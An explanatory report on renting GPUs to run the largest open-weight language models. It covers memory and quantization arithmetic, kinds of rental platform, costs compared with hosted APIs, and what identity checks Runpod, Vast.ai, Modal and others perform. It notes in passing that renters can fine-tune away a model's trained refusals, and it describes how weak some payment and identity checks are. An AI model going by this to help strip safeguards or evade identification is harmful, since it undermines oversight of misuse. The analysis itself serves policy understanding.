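# Renting GPUs to run the largest open-weight AI models: identity checks, usage rules and what platforms can see

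## Why the largest open-weight models need rented machines

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it continues a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face, and anyone with enough hardware can then run or change the model. These models are called open-weight.

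The largest open-weight models are free to download, but they need far more fast memory than a home computer has. People can instead rent more powerful machines by the hour. Runpod offers machines with up to eight data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and bills by the second, while Vast.ai runs a marketplace where many independent owners rent out theirs. A private person can therefore run a trillion-parameter model for an afternoon, and the model's developer cannot monitor or prevent it. This is why people concerned about AI misuse have begun to ask what the rental platforms know about their customers.

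The largest open-weight models come close to the closed ones on some public tests. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). The gap is wider on tasks that outsiders cannot train on. On a private software-engineering test, Amazon (2026) measured 58.6% for K3.1 Pro and 85.3% for Opus 5.5.

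### Self-hosting and hosted APIs

Most people who use an open-weight model never download its weights. They send requests to a hosted inference API, a service that runs its own copy of the model and charges for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The operator receives every prompt and can log it, filter it or close the user's account. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware one owns or rents, with software one controls.

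Runpod offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a shared endpoint or on a dedicated rented machine. Endpoint customers get an answer within seconds and pay per token, but they cannot retrain the model or adjust the program that runs it. A dedicated machine takes about an hour to set up, and the customer pays for every second, even when it is idle, but can change every setting and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Runpod recommends the endpoint for most workloads because it costs less.

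People who self-host usually have reasons other than price. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM* gives the common ones: the data stay within the user's own infrastructure, and the user can customize the model's behavior. The first applies only loosely to a rented machine, because somebody else owns the hardware. Renters can also fine-tune the model however they like, including to remove its trained refusals.

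### The memory arithmetic

To produce one token, a GPU has to read the weights that take part in the calculation and multiply them with the text so far. It then does the same for the next token, and the next. Data-center GPUs have memory that delivers several terabytes per second for exactly this purpose, and a model runs at full speed only if its weights sit there. The space they take is simple to work out:

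memory for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Each parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, long the standard precision for publishing models. It takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good model to practice on. It has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which work on any one token, and it accepts up to 128,000 tokens of text, according to DeepSeek. The company published it in 8-bit form, so the weights take 671 GB. (Hugging Face lists 685 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, traces the other 14 billion to an add-on module for predicting several tokens at once.)

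The best consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. R1 would need 28 of the 24 GB cards or 21 of the 32 GB cards, but a home computer has room for only one or two. The standard data-center machine of R1's day had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, for a total of 640 GB, which is 31 GB less than R1 needs. The next Nvidia chip, the H200, has 141 GB, and eight of them hold 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. R1 fits in that memory with 457 GB left over.

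The model needs some of that space for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from each layer for every token already in a conversation. Recomputing them at every step would be far too slow. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and with the number of conversations the machine handles at once. R1 has 61 layers and keeps 576 numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, that is 61 × 576 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes per token, or about 9 GB for one conversation of full length. The spare 457 GB would hold around fifty such conversations, somewhat fewer in practice because the serving software also needs working space. R1's cache is already compressed. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing center, says the same compression method makes Kimi K2.5's cache about ten times smaller.

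Quantization shrinks the weights by replacing each number with the nearest value from a short list (16 values, at 4 bits) and storing a shared scale factor for each small group of numbers. R1 at 4 bits takes about 336 GB plus a few percent for the scale factors, so the eight 80 GB GPUs that could not load it before can now hold it with close to 300 GB free. Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source program for serving models, found that two Nvidia B300 GPUs with 288 GB each can hold the 4-bit weights of DeepSeek models from R1's generation.

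Quantization introduces rounding error, which matters more for some jobs than others. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* documents a French model almost exactly the size of R1. The 8-bit version runs on one machine with eight H200s, and the 4-bit version runs on H100s or the older A100s. The page recommends the 8-bit version for anyone who plans to fine-tune, because it can be more precise.

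### Why mixture of experts does not save memory

R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for a given token, but all of them are held in memory because of its design, called mixture of experts. Most of R1's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts. A router in each of these layers scores the experts for each token and sends the token to eight of them. The choice can change with each token and each layer, so any expert may be needed next.

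Thunder Compute, another GPU rental company, explains that the router can only pick experts that are loaded, so active parameters determine the speed and total parameters determine how many GPUs to rent. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. R1 therefore does about 74 billion operations per token instead of the 1.3 trillion it would do if all its parameters were active, but it needs the same amount of memory either way.

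This suits a company with many customers, because hundreds of simultaneous conversations keep all the experts in use and the customers share the cost of the memory. A single user with one conversation pays for the same memory but leaves nearly all of it idle at any moment.

### The models of late 2026

Since R1, the largest open models have grown about fourfold in parameters, and developers have offset part of that growth by publishing the weights at lower precision. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding during the later stages of training so the model learned to work with it. The 4-bit weights are the original product, and no 16-bit version exists to compress.

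At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB, but the files that Runpod downloaded came to 1,560.94 GB. The dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* imply that the experts account for about 2.72 trillion parameters. Every group of 32 shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage per parameter from 4 bits to 4.25, or 1,446 GB for all the experts. The other 57 billion or so parameters (the attention layers, the image encoder and so on) stay at 16 bits and add about 114 GB.

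Those extra gigabytes determine which machines can run K3. By Runpod's count, eight B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory in total, 25 GB less than the weights alone require. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, and Runpod runs K3 on such a machine for about $72 an hour, with conversations of up to 128,000 tokens instead of the model's full million. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a similar minimum of eight GB300s, a related chip. Older chips also work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack, a GPU cloud, served K3 on 32 H100s across four machines, although vLLM's official instructions do not list the H100. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for heavy use, so a single machine is only enough for a small team.

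K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 and probably needs about as much memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face has the tag "8-bit precision", but the site also attaches this tag to some files of packed 4-bit numbers. If the weights were truly 8-bit, they would take up 2.8 TB, too much even for eight B300s.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8, from August 2026, is nearly as large, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek publishes both with the expert parameters at 4 bits and most of the others at 8 bits. NVIDIA lists slightly more parameters for later revisions, with 1.65 trillion for the August version of V4-Pro and 304 billion for the summer version of V4-Flash.

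Two Western models joined them this fall. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Amazon Ergo followed on December 1 with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026).

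The table compares the size of each model's weights with the memory of four common eight-GPU machines. The K3 figure is measured, and the others come from the formula. The formula's figures are a little low because they leave out scale factors and any layers at higher precision. "Tight" means less than a quarter of the memory would remain for the cache and everything else.

| Model | Weights | 8 × H100 (640 GB) | 8 × H200 (1,128 GB) | 8 × B200 (1,536 GB) | 8 × B300 (2,304 GB) |
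|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit as published | 671 GB | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, cut to 4 bits | 336 GB | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,561 GB | no | no | no | yes |
| Qwen3.8, at 8 bits | 2,400 GB | no | no | no | no |
| Qwen3.8, at 4 bits | 1,200 GB | no | no | tight | yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, as published | 800 GB or more | no | yes | yes | yes |
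| DeepSeek V4-Flash, as published | 142 GB or more | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon Ergo, at 8 bits | 1,100 GB | no | tight | yes | yes |
| Amazon Ergo, at 4 bits | 550 GB | tight | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral Large 4, at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | no | tight | yes | yes |
| Mistral Large 4, at 4 bits | 500 GB | tight | yes | yes | yes |

The formula can understate the memory a model needs, so a tight fit may not be enough. For the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* puts the memory requirement at about 640 GB in total, well above the formula's 500 GB. The project verified this version on machines with eight H200s or four B300s.

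### How far a home machine gets

None of these models fits on a consumer graphics card. It is harder to say whether they are "too large for consumer hardware", because there are several ways to run a model that doesn't fit on the card.

People who report running R1 on a laptop are usually running one of six smaller models that DeepSeek released with it, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them through distillation, fine-tuning existing models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on text that R1 had produced. They imitate R1's reasoning and do well for their size, but they have a different architecture and a small fraction of the parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version takes about 16 GB at 4 bits and runs comfortably on a 24 GB card. Download tools often list these models under R1's name, which explains much of the confusion.

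Some desktop computers are an exception because their processor and graphics unit share one large pool of memory. The top version of Apple's Mac Studio released in March 2025 offered up to 512 GB, with a bandwidth of 819 GB per second. The full R1 fits in that memory once its weights are rounded to 4 bits. For each token, the machine must read 37 billion active parameters at half a byte each, or 18.5 GB, so its speed can't exceed 819 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 44 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, and long prompts take a while to process. V4-Flash, a much newer model, needs less than half as much memory as R1. A buyer willing to pay for the top of the range can therefore run either model at home without renting. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB, doesn't have quite enough memory for V4-Flash at its published precision, but owners can link two or more of them.

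The same Mac has too little memory for the largest models. V4-Pro needs at least 800 GB. Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits would fill nearly all of the Mac's 512 GB, leaving almost no room for the operating system and the cache. Quantizing to 3 bits would make models of about a trillion parameters fit, but would lose some more accuracy. Even a "1-bit" version of K3 from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, is too large. Runpod gives its size as 594 GB, which works out at about 1.7 bits per parameter on average.

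The remaining route is to keep most of the model in ordinary RAM, which is much cheaper than GPU memory but much slower. The parts of R1 that work on every token, roughly 17 billion parameters, fit on a 24 GB card at 8 bits, and the experts can stay in RAM. Mixture of experts helps because the processor has to read only the eight chosen experts in each layer, about 10 GB per token at 4 bits. A typical desktop moves around 90 GB per second, which would allow at most nine tokens per second, but few desktop boards accept the 330 GB of RAM that the experts need. A server board with twelve memory channels accepts that much and moves about 460 GB per second. Enthusiasts build such machines, though it is debatable whether they count as consumer hardware. Reading the experts from a fast solid-state drive, at perhaps 7 GB per second, also works in principle but takes more than a second per token.

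K3 runs much worse on a machine of this kind. Its always-active parts alone take about 114 GB at 16 bits, more than three 32 GB cards can hold. If everything sits in RAM, the server board has to move about 137 GB for each token, which limits it to three or four tokens per second. K3 also writes out its reasoning before every answer, and the user cannot switch this off. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take most of an hour. In a data center, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) measured 118 tokens per second for each user on 16 GB300 chips, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. At those speeds, ten thousand tokens take roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

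## Kinds of GPU rental and what a large model costs to run on them

GPU rental services differ in who owns the machine, who chooses the software on it, and who handles users' requests to the model.

On a GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai, a machine's owner, or host, installs the platform's management software, lists the machine and sets a price. The customer, or renter, chooses an offer and decides what runs on the machine. Anyone can become a host, and the offers include consumer graphics cards as well as data-center machines. Runpod's Community Cloud also draws on individual owners but gives them less freedom to set prices. On-demand prices are uniform, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, and hosts can only set a minimum bid for spot rentals, which cost less because the platform may interrupt them.

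Both platforms also offer machines in vetted data centers. Runpod calls this its Secure Cloud and uses buildings in the top two tiers of the industry's four-tier scale for backup power and cooling. On Vast.ai, "Secure Cloud" is a search filter that shows only data-center companies whose certificates Vast.ai has checked. Neither label means that the platform owns the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* criticizes Runpod for not telling renters which provider's hardware they will get. Some customers told SemiAnalysis that they start and stop machines repeatedly until they get a good one.

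Serverless GPU services choose the machine for the renter. The renter packages a model and its code, and the service supplies a web address for requests. When a request comes in, the service finds a free GPU, starts the renter's program on it and passes the request along. It stops the program when requests stop, and the renter pays only for the running time. Runpod and Vast.ai sell this alongside ordinary rental. Modal, a New York company, specializes in it and offers H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Sacra's *RunPod Undercuts Serverless API Pricing*.

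Akash Network matches renters with hardware owners through a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. The renter publishes a description of the program and the hardware it needs, providers bid, and the renter accepts one bid. The blockchain records the order, the bids and the lease, as well as the deposit from which the provider is paid. No central company has to approve the match, although most renters go through a website that Akash's developers run. Much like in a marketplace rental, the renter runs a program of their choice on a stranger's machine.

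The table adds the hosted inference API for contrast.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | Who chooses the model and software | Who handles requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU marketplace (Vast.ai, Runpod Community Cloud) | Independent hosts | Renter | Renter |
| Vetted data centers (Runpod Secure Cloud, Vast.ai's filter) | Data-center companies | Renter | Renter |
| Serverless GPU service (Runpod Serverless, Modal) | The service or its suppliers | Renter | The service receives them and passes them to the renter's program |
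| Blockchain network (Akash) | Independent providers | Renter | Renter |
| Hosted inference API | The API company or its suppliers | The API company | The API company |

### Runpod closes its marketplace to new hosts

Runpod stopped accepting new Community Cloud hosts in February 2026. Plushcap's *February 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates the announcement to February 24. In *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process*, McKeag attributed the decision to the company's growth, explaining that more customers wanted infrastructure certified for uses such as handling American medical records, and that Secure Cloud had grown large enough to offer the range of GPUs that once required individual hosts. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Existing hosts can stay, renters can still use their machines, and Runpod has set no date to shut the program down.

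The explanation fits the rest of Runpod's year. The company obtained a verification for medical and European privacy rules in the same month and an international security certificate in September. Such certificates are hard to extend to a machine in somebody's garage. In October, Runpod reported annualized revenue of $325 million, up from $120 million in January, and cited demand from large companies as one cause. The closure therefore looks like a commercial decision, and nothing in the announcement suggests Runpod was worried about what renters were doing.

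Runpod's pool of individual hosts can now only shrink, while Vast.ai still invites anyone to become a host. Renters who prefer a small independent host will increasingly find one on Vast.ai or Akash.

### One rental from start to finish

The renter first opens an account and pays in advance. Runpod and Vast.ai hold the money as credit and deduct from it while a machine runs.

Vast.ai lists individual offers with their price, location and reliability, and the renter picks a particular host. On Runpod, the renter picks a GPU type, the number of GPUs and a region, and Runpod assigns the machine. A renter can also link several machines. Runpod's *3,200 Gbps Infiniband GPU Clusters* states that anyone can rent two linked machines on demand, with up to 16 GPUs in total, and that customers who want up to 64 GPUs must request a higher spending limit. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB of memory, enough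 to hold even Kimi K3's weights.

The software comes as a container, a package holding a program and its files that runs in isolation from other customers' programs on the same machine. The renter chooses the container, which can be a ready-made template or come from a public library such as Docker Hub, and the platform's software on the host's machine downloads and starts it. The renter then gets a command line inside the container and can install or change almost anything there. Runpod's *Overview* mentions a few limits, including that renters cannot run Windows or start further containers.

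Next, the renter's program downloads the weights. At one gigabyte per second, DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB take about 11 minutes, during which the renter is already paying for the GPUs. Vast.ai's hosts also charge for data transfer, at rates they set, while Runpod does not. The serving program must then copy the weights into GPU memory and prepare its calculation routines. One part of that preparation takes about ten minutes, according to the DeepSeek R1 guide for SGLang, an open-source serving program.

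When the model is ready, the renter's program answers requests from the renter alone or from the renter's customers. The platform meters the time and keeps the connection open, but has no part in composing the answers.

The renter also has to end the rental. Stopping the machine frees the GPUs for someone else, but the platform keeps charging for stored files until the renter deletes them. On Runpod, keeping 700 GB on a stopped machine's disk costs $140 a month. Keeping it on a network volume, which is separate from any one machine, costs $49 a month, and the renter can attach the volume to another machine later.

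A suitable machine may not be free when a renter needs it. In *RunPod is a poor cloud GPU service for running a Boltz server*, Goddard (2026) described a class in January in which each student was supposed to rent a machine to predict protein structures. The software was on Runpod storage in one Illinois data center, and on the day of the class every suitable machine there was taken.

With a serverless service, the renter supplies the container and names the model, and the service takes over choosing, starting and shutting down machines. Large models suit this arrangement poorly because each fresh start means loading hundreds of gigabytes. Runpod's *We're officially SOC 2 Type II Compliant* describes a partial remedy, the Model Store. A customer names a model on Hugging Face, and Runpod looks for a machine that already has a copy. If there is none, Runpod downloads the model before billing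 starts.

### Borderline cases

Some self-hosting products feel much like using an API. Vast.ai's Model Library, for example, has ready-to-run templates for popular open-weight models. The renter clicks on one, and a few minutes later a working model is available at a web address. This is still self-hosting because the template's author has no control over the running model, and the renter can open a command line, swap the weights for a modified version, or switch off a filter that came with the template.

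Dedicated endpoints are harder to classify. API companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI reserve GPUs for a single customer and charge by the hour, as in a GPU rental, instead of by the token. But the company still runs the serving software and receives the requests. If the customer can only choose from the company's list of models, this is a hosted API with different pricing. If the customer can upload weights, including weights fine-tuned elsewhere, the customer controls the model's behavior and the arrangement is closer to a serverless GPU service.

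A company can also sell several of these services. Runpod rents machines, runs a serverless service and sells access to models it chooses through what it calls public endpoints. Akash also offers an API, AkashML, which runs on machines in its network. Sacra's *Serverless GPU Margin Compression* describes Replicate as combining tools for packaging one's own model with a public directory of models. Any statement about what Runpod or Akash can see or control therefore has to specify the product.

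A company can also rent GPUs from one platform and sell API access to the models it runs on them. Segmind offers developers more than 150 models through its own API, and Sacra reports that Segmind runs models on Runpod's serverless service. Runpod's records list Segmind as the renter, and Runpod has no contract with the people who write the prompts.

### The price of a machine for DeepSeek-R1

R1 in its published 8-bit form fits on one machine with eight H200s. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the H200 at $5.29 an hour on Secure Cloud in late November 2026, so eight cost $42.32 an hour. Renting them for a four-hour evening costs about $169, and renting them continuously for a month (730 hours) costs about $30,900.

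Prices elsewhere vary widely for the same chip. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Guide 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by Akash, compares several providers and lists Akash as the cheapest. In the table, hourly prices quoted per GPU are multiplied by eight.

| Eight-GPU machine | Date of price | Per hour | Four-hour evening | 730-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, Runpod Community Cloud (lowest price) | November 2026 | $28.72 | $115 | $20,966 |
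| H200, Akash | October 2026 | $30.80 | $123 | $22,484 |
| H200, Runpod Secure Cloud | November 2026 | $42.32 | $169 | $30,894 |
| H200, Amazon Web Services | August 2026 | $63.30 | $253 | $46,206 |
| H200, Microsoft Azure | August 2026 | $84.80 | $339 | $61,904 |
| A100 PCIe, Runpod Secure Cloud (R1 at 4 bits only) | November 2026 | $16.72 | $67 | $12,206 |

The prices in the two cheapest H200 rows are somewhat optimistic, because R1 needs eight GPUs in the same machine and a low price for one does not guarantee that any host has eight free. Vast.ai has no row because its hosts set their own prices, which change continuously. CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing* (2026) lists August prices from $0.02 to $6.25 per GPU-hour, for everything from old gaming cards to the newest data-center chips. The A100 row shows how much quantization can save for someone who accepts the loss of accuracy.

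Prices have risen quickly this year, so older guides are misleading. On July 20, Runpod charged $4.39 for an H200 and $2.99 for the fastest version of the H100, according to Team Vast's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026). By late November, the H200 cost 21% more and the same version of the H100 cost 47% more. Runpod's *The GPU supply supercycle is here* attributes the increases to a shortage of memory chips, advance purchases by the largest cloud companies, and Nvidia's decision to stop making the H100 and H200. Runpod has an interest in telling customers to reserve early, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the same trend. Demand for older chips held up even after the arrival of the newer Blackwell generation, which should have lowered their rents, and memory prices rose sharply in early 2026.

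Buying makes little sense for occasional use. Narahari puts a server with eight H200s at about $370,000, which would pay for 8,743 hours on Runpod's Secure Cloud. That is a year of continuous use, or about six years at four hours an evening. The owner also has to power and cool the server, whose GPUs alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts, and Narahari expects such costs to delay the break-even point by several months. The comparison leaves out the server's resale value, which would favor buying.

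SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning an H200 costs one of the biggest cloud companies $1.22 an hour, less than a quarter of what Runpod charges to rent one.

### When renting beats an API

An API customer pays only for tokens, so the comparison depends on how busy the rented machine is. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page, on a site that forwards requests to competing API companies, listed the May 2025 update of R1 in late November at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.15 per million output tokens. Take a request with 8,000 tokens of input, such as a long document, and 1,000 tokens of output:

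API cost per request = 8,000 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $2.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00615

Runpod charges $42.32 an hour, which would buy about 6,900 such requests. Renting is cheaper only if the machine handles more than that every hour it is on. Over a month, that is five million requests, or 45 billion tokens.

Eight H200s may not be able to handle enough requests for the renter to break even. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured a peak of 2,965 tokens per second per GPU on requests with these input and output lengths, counting both input and output tokens. At that rate, eight GPUs could handle about 9,500 requests an hour. But reaching the peak requires serving so many users at once that each gets an answer slowly. At a faster 50 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.34 per million tokens for a large cloud company. With its estimate of $1.22 per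 GPU-hour, that implies about 3,200 requests an hour for all eight GPUs, less than half of what the renter needs to break even.

Newer chips generate more tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* reports 4,610 per GPU at the same speed for each user. Four B200s can hold R1 at 4 bits, and Runpod rents all four for $31.96 an hour.

| Machine and speed per user | Rent per hour | Requests per hour to match the API | Requests per hour it can serve |
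|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H200, Secure Cloud, at peak load | $42.32 | 6,900 | 9,500 |
| 8 × H200, Secure Cloud, 50 tokens per second | $42.32 | 6,900 | 3,200 |
| 8 × H200, Community Cloud, 50 tokens per second | $28.72 | 4,700 | 3,200 |
| 4 × B200, Secure Cloud, 50 tokens per second | $31.96 | 5,200 | 7,400 |

The API companies on OpenRouter delivered 19 to 43 tokens per second, so a fair comparison for the H200s lies between the first two rows. Renting B200s is cheaper than using the API if the renter keeps them at least 70% busy the whole time they are on, but few small firms have demand that steady.

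The capacity figures also depend on expert tuning, and some of SemiAnalysis' best H200 results used several machines. *llm ie benchmarks* recorded about 1,140 output tokens per second for R1 on a single machine with eight H200s, using 2025 software and requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. An hour of that work would cost just under $10 through the API. A renter who installs the software without much tuning might get a speed between that result and SemiAnalysis'.

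The result is similar for a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. NVIDIA lists a throughput of about 1,319 tokens per second per GPU for it on eight H200s in May 2026, again with eight times as much input as output. At Runpod's current price, that comes to $1.11 per million tokens. The rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* for its own API average $0.81 off-peak and $1.61 at peak times for the same mixture. Renting would therefore be cheaper during the 35 peak hours each week, provided the machine ran at full capacity. Responses would be slow, since each user got only about eight tokens per second even with half as many simultaneous requests.

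API companies have an advantage partly because they pool many customers, which keeps their machines busy when any one customer is idle. They can also charge less by responding more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found in 2025 that DeepSeek kept its R1 service cheap partly by making users wait many seconds for the first token.

Serverless rental reduces the cost of idle time. Runpod charges $6.99 an hour for a serverless H200, a third more than for an ordinary one, so serverless is cheaper if the GPUs are busy less than about three quarters of the time. Vast.ai adds no surcharge for serverless. The saving shrinks if requests arrive so irregularly that the service has to keep reloading the model.

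Renting costs a single person far more than using the API. Someone who kept R1 writing at 40 tokens per second for four hours, with eight times as many input tokens as output tokens, would pay about $3.50 through the API. Renting an eight-GPU machine for those four hours costs $169, roughly 48 times as much. A private renter is paying for control or for the experience of running the model. A fine-tuned version of R1 may not be sold through any shared API, in which case the API's per-token price is irrelevant.

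## What platforms learn about who is renting

A renter on Runpod or Vast.ai has to open an account and pay money into it before starting a first GPU. Whether that counts as an identity check depends on the definition, because companies use the term for at least four things: a reachable account, a traceable payment, a declared name and address, and a verified identity.

A reachable account is a confirmed email address or a login through another company, such as Google or GitHub. It proves that somebody could use that address or login on the day of sign-up. New email addresses are free, so this check stops almost nobody. It can still help an investigator identify the customer, because platforms usually also log when the customer visited and from which IP address, and the email company or internet provider may know who that was.

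Banks must identify their account holders, so investigators can usually trace a card payment to a named person. But an approved charge doesn't prove that the renter owns the card, since a stolen card can work until the owner or the bank notices. Some payments are harder to trace. A prepaid card may have no named holder. A cryptocurrency transfer stays on a public ledger that shows only wallet numbers, but investigators can get a name if an exchange or payment company along the way has identified its customer.

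Customers enter their own name and address, which are easy to invent and prove nothing on their own. Most customers have no reason to lie, so the declared name is usually a good lead, but it is least reliable for the people an investigator most wants to find. The details become more useful when someone compares them with another record, such as the billing address at the customer's bank. Incomplete or false details can also give the platform a contractual reason to act. OVHcloud's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) allow the French cloud company to ask for supporting documents and to refuse or deactivate such an account.

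Verifying an identity requires a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which customers prove who they are with documents or official records. They typically upload a passport or driver's license and take a live picture or video so the verifier can compare their face with the document. Companies go through an equivalent check called know-your-business (KYB). Passing under a false name takes a convincing forgery or a real person willing to lend their identity, which is much harder than inventing an address. The investigator gets a legal name, a date of birth and often a copy of the document. The check establishes only who opened the account, and someone else may be using it later.

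Platforms often describe a payment as proof of identity. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* says the cloud company uses payment information to verify customers' identity and keep out spammers and bots. Vultr's *Why do I need to enter a payment method* gives the same reason, although Vultr also accepts digital currencies through the processor BitPay. A card links the account to someone a bank knows, but a cryptocurrency payment may show Vultr only that the customer controls a wallet with enough money in it. Either kind of payment still makes it expensive to open thousands of accounts, which is the problem the two companies mention.

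### Runpod, Vast.ai and Modal

Runpod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the information customers might give the company: name, email address, billing and mailing addresses, phone number, employer, and any linked Google or GitHub profile. The list does not separate required information from optional information. Runpod also logs IP addresses, device details and approximate location. It may add information from public records and commercial data providers, and it may give data to the police. It sets no fixed period for keeping any of this data.

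Users also agree not to submit sensitive information, including government identification numbers and medical and financial information. The clause is in a passage about content that users upload, so Runpod is probably trying to avoid responsibility for sensitive data it has no use for, rather than choosing not to identify customers. Under the same policy, residents of certain US states may have to show government identification if they ask Runpod for a copy of their personal data or ask it to delete that data. Runpod's documents describe no such requirement for renting eight H200s with a card.

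Runpod's *Billing overview* lists cards, cryptocurrency and, for transactions over $5,000, invoices payable by bank transfer as payment methods. Runpod accepts prepaid cards but asks for deposits of at least $100 with them, instead of the usual $10. Customers who pay with cryptocurrency must first complete "any required KYC verification", so they may face a stricter check than card customers, whose banks have already identified them. Outside processors handle these payments, so any identity documents probably go to a processor rather than Runpod.

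Runpod also limits new customers' spending, by default to $80 an hour across all machines. The limit rises automatically as the account builds up a history, and customers who want more immediately have to describe their use case to the support team. Runpod presents the limit as protection against runaway bills. It does little to restrict access to the largest models, since the eight-GPU machines for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 each cost less than $80 an hour, and a new customer can rent either one without describing a use case. Sixteen H200s would slightly exceed the limit, at $84.64 an hour on Secure Cloud.

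Runpod screens payments. According to Stripe, which processes them, Runpod uses a fraud detection service called Radar and "fingerprinting", a way of recognizing repeat users. This is meant to reduce chargebacks, where a bank reverses a disputed payment, and to stop people from claiming promotional credit they are not entitled to. A renter with a genuine card passes this screening regardless of what they intend to run.

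Vast.ai asks renters to confirm an email address and deposit at least $5. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, addresses, phone numbers and payment details among the information it may collect. Users don't have to provide any of it, but some features may be unavailable if they refuse. Vast.ai's *Billing* lists card payments through Stripe and cryptocurrency payments through BitPay and Crypto.com. Card numbers go straight to Stripe, so Vast.ai never sees them. If a customer leaves the name on an invoice blank, the bill goes to an email address.

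Vast.ai may compare personal details across accounts to find people who use several identities, and it keeps a history of changed details in case it later suspects fraud. It also keeps some records after a customer deletes an account. It reserves the right to disclose data when a government agency requests cooperation, even without a subpoena or court order. These practices can expose a careless fraudster, but they depend on the information the customer originally supplied.

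Modal, the serverless GPU service, requires every customer to keep a payment method on file. According to Modal's *Billing*, customers enter it on a page run by Stripe, and Modal charges them monthly and also whenever usage passes certain thresholds. Runpod and Vast.ai take payment in advance, whereas Modal briefly extends credit to customers it doesn't know. It limits the risk of nonpayment by tying each customer's maximum monthly budget to their record of successful charges.

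Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) requires customers to give accurate billing contact information and to promise that they are a legal entity in good standing where they were formed. Private individuals also accept this agreement when they create an account, although the wording suits a company. ConductAtlas' *Modal Privacy Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' legal documents, mentions names, phone numbers, postal addresses and IP addresses. Modal therefore has a payment record and some details that customers supply themselves, much like Runpod.

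Other companies strengthen the payment check without asking for a document. Genesis Cloud, a GPU provider, accepts only cards with 3D Secure, a system in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase. It also places a temporary $1 hold on the card and does not accept prepaid cards by default (Panchal, 2025, *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*). DigitalOcean refuses all prepaid and virtual cards. These rules make it more likely that a card payment can be traced to the actual renter.

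### Platforms that verify renters

A few GPU marketplaces require KYC checks for every customer. Solidus AI Tech's *Compute Marketplace* terms require customers to complete KYC, KYB or both before using the service. Solidus also issues a cryptocurrency token and offers a debit card, and identity checks are common in those businesses, so the rule may have little to do with AI. The terms are weak evidence of what happens in practice, since the governing law clause still contains a template's instruction to insert a jurisdiction, which suggests that nobody reviewed the document closely.

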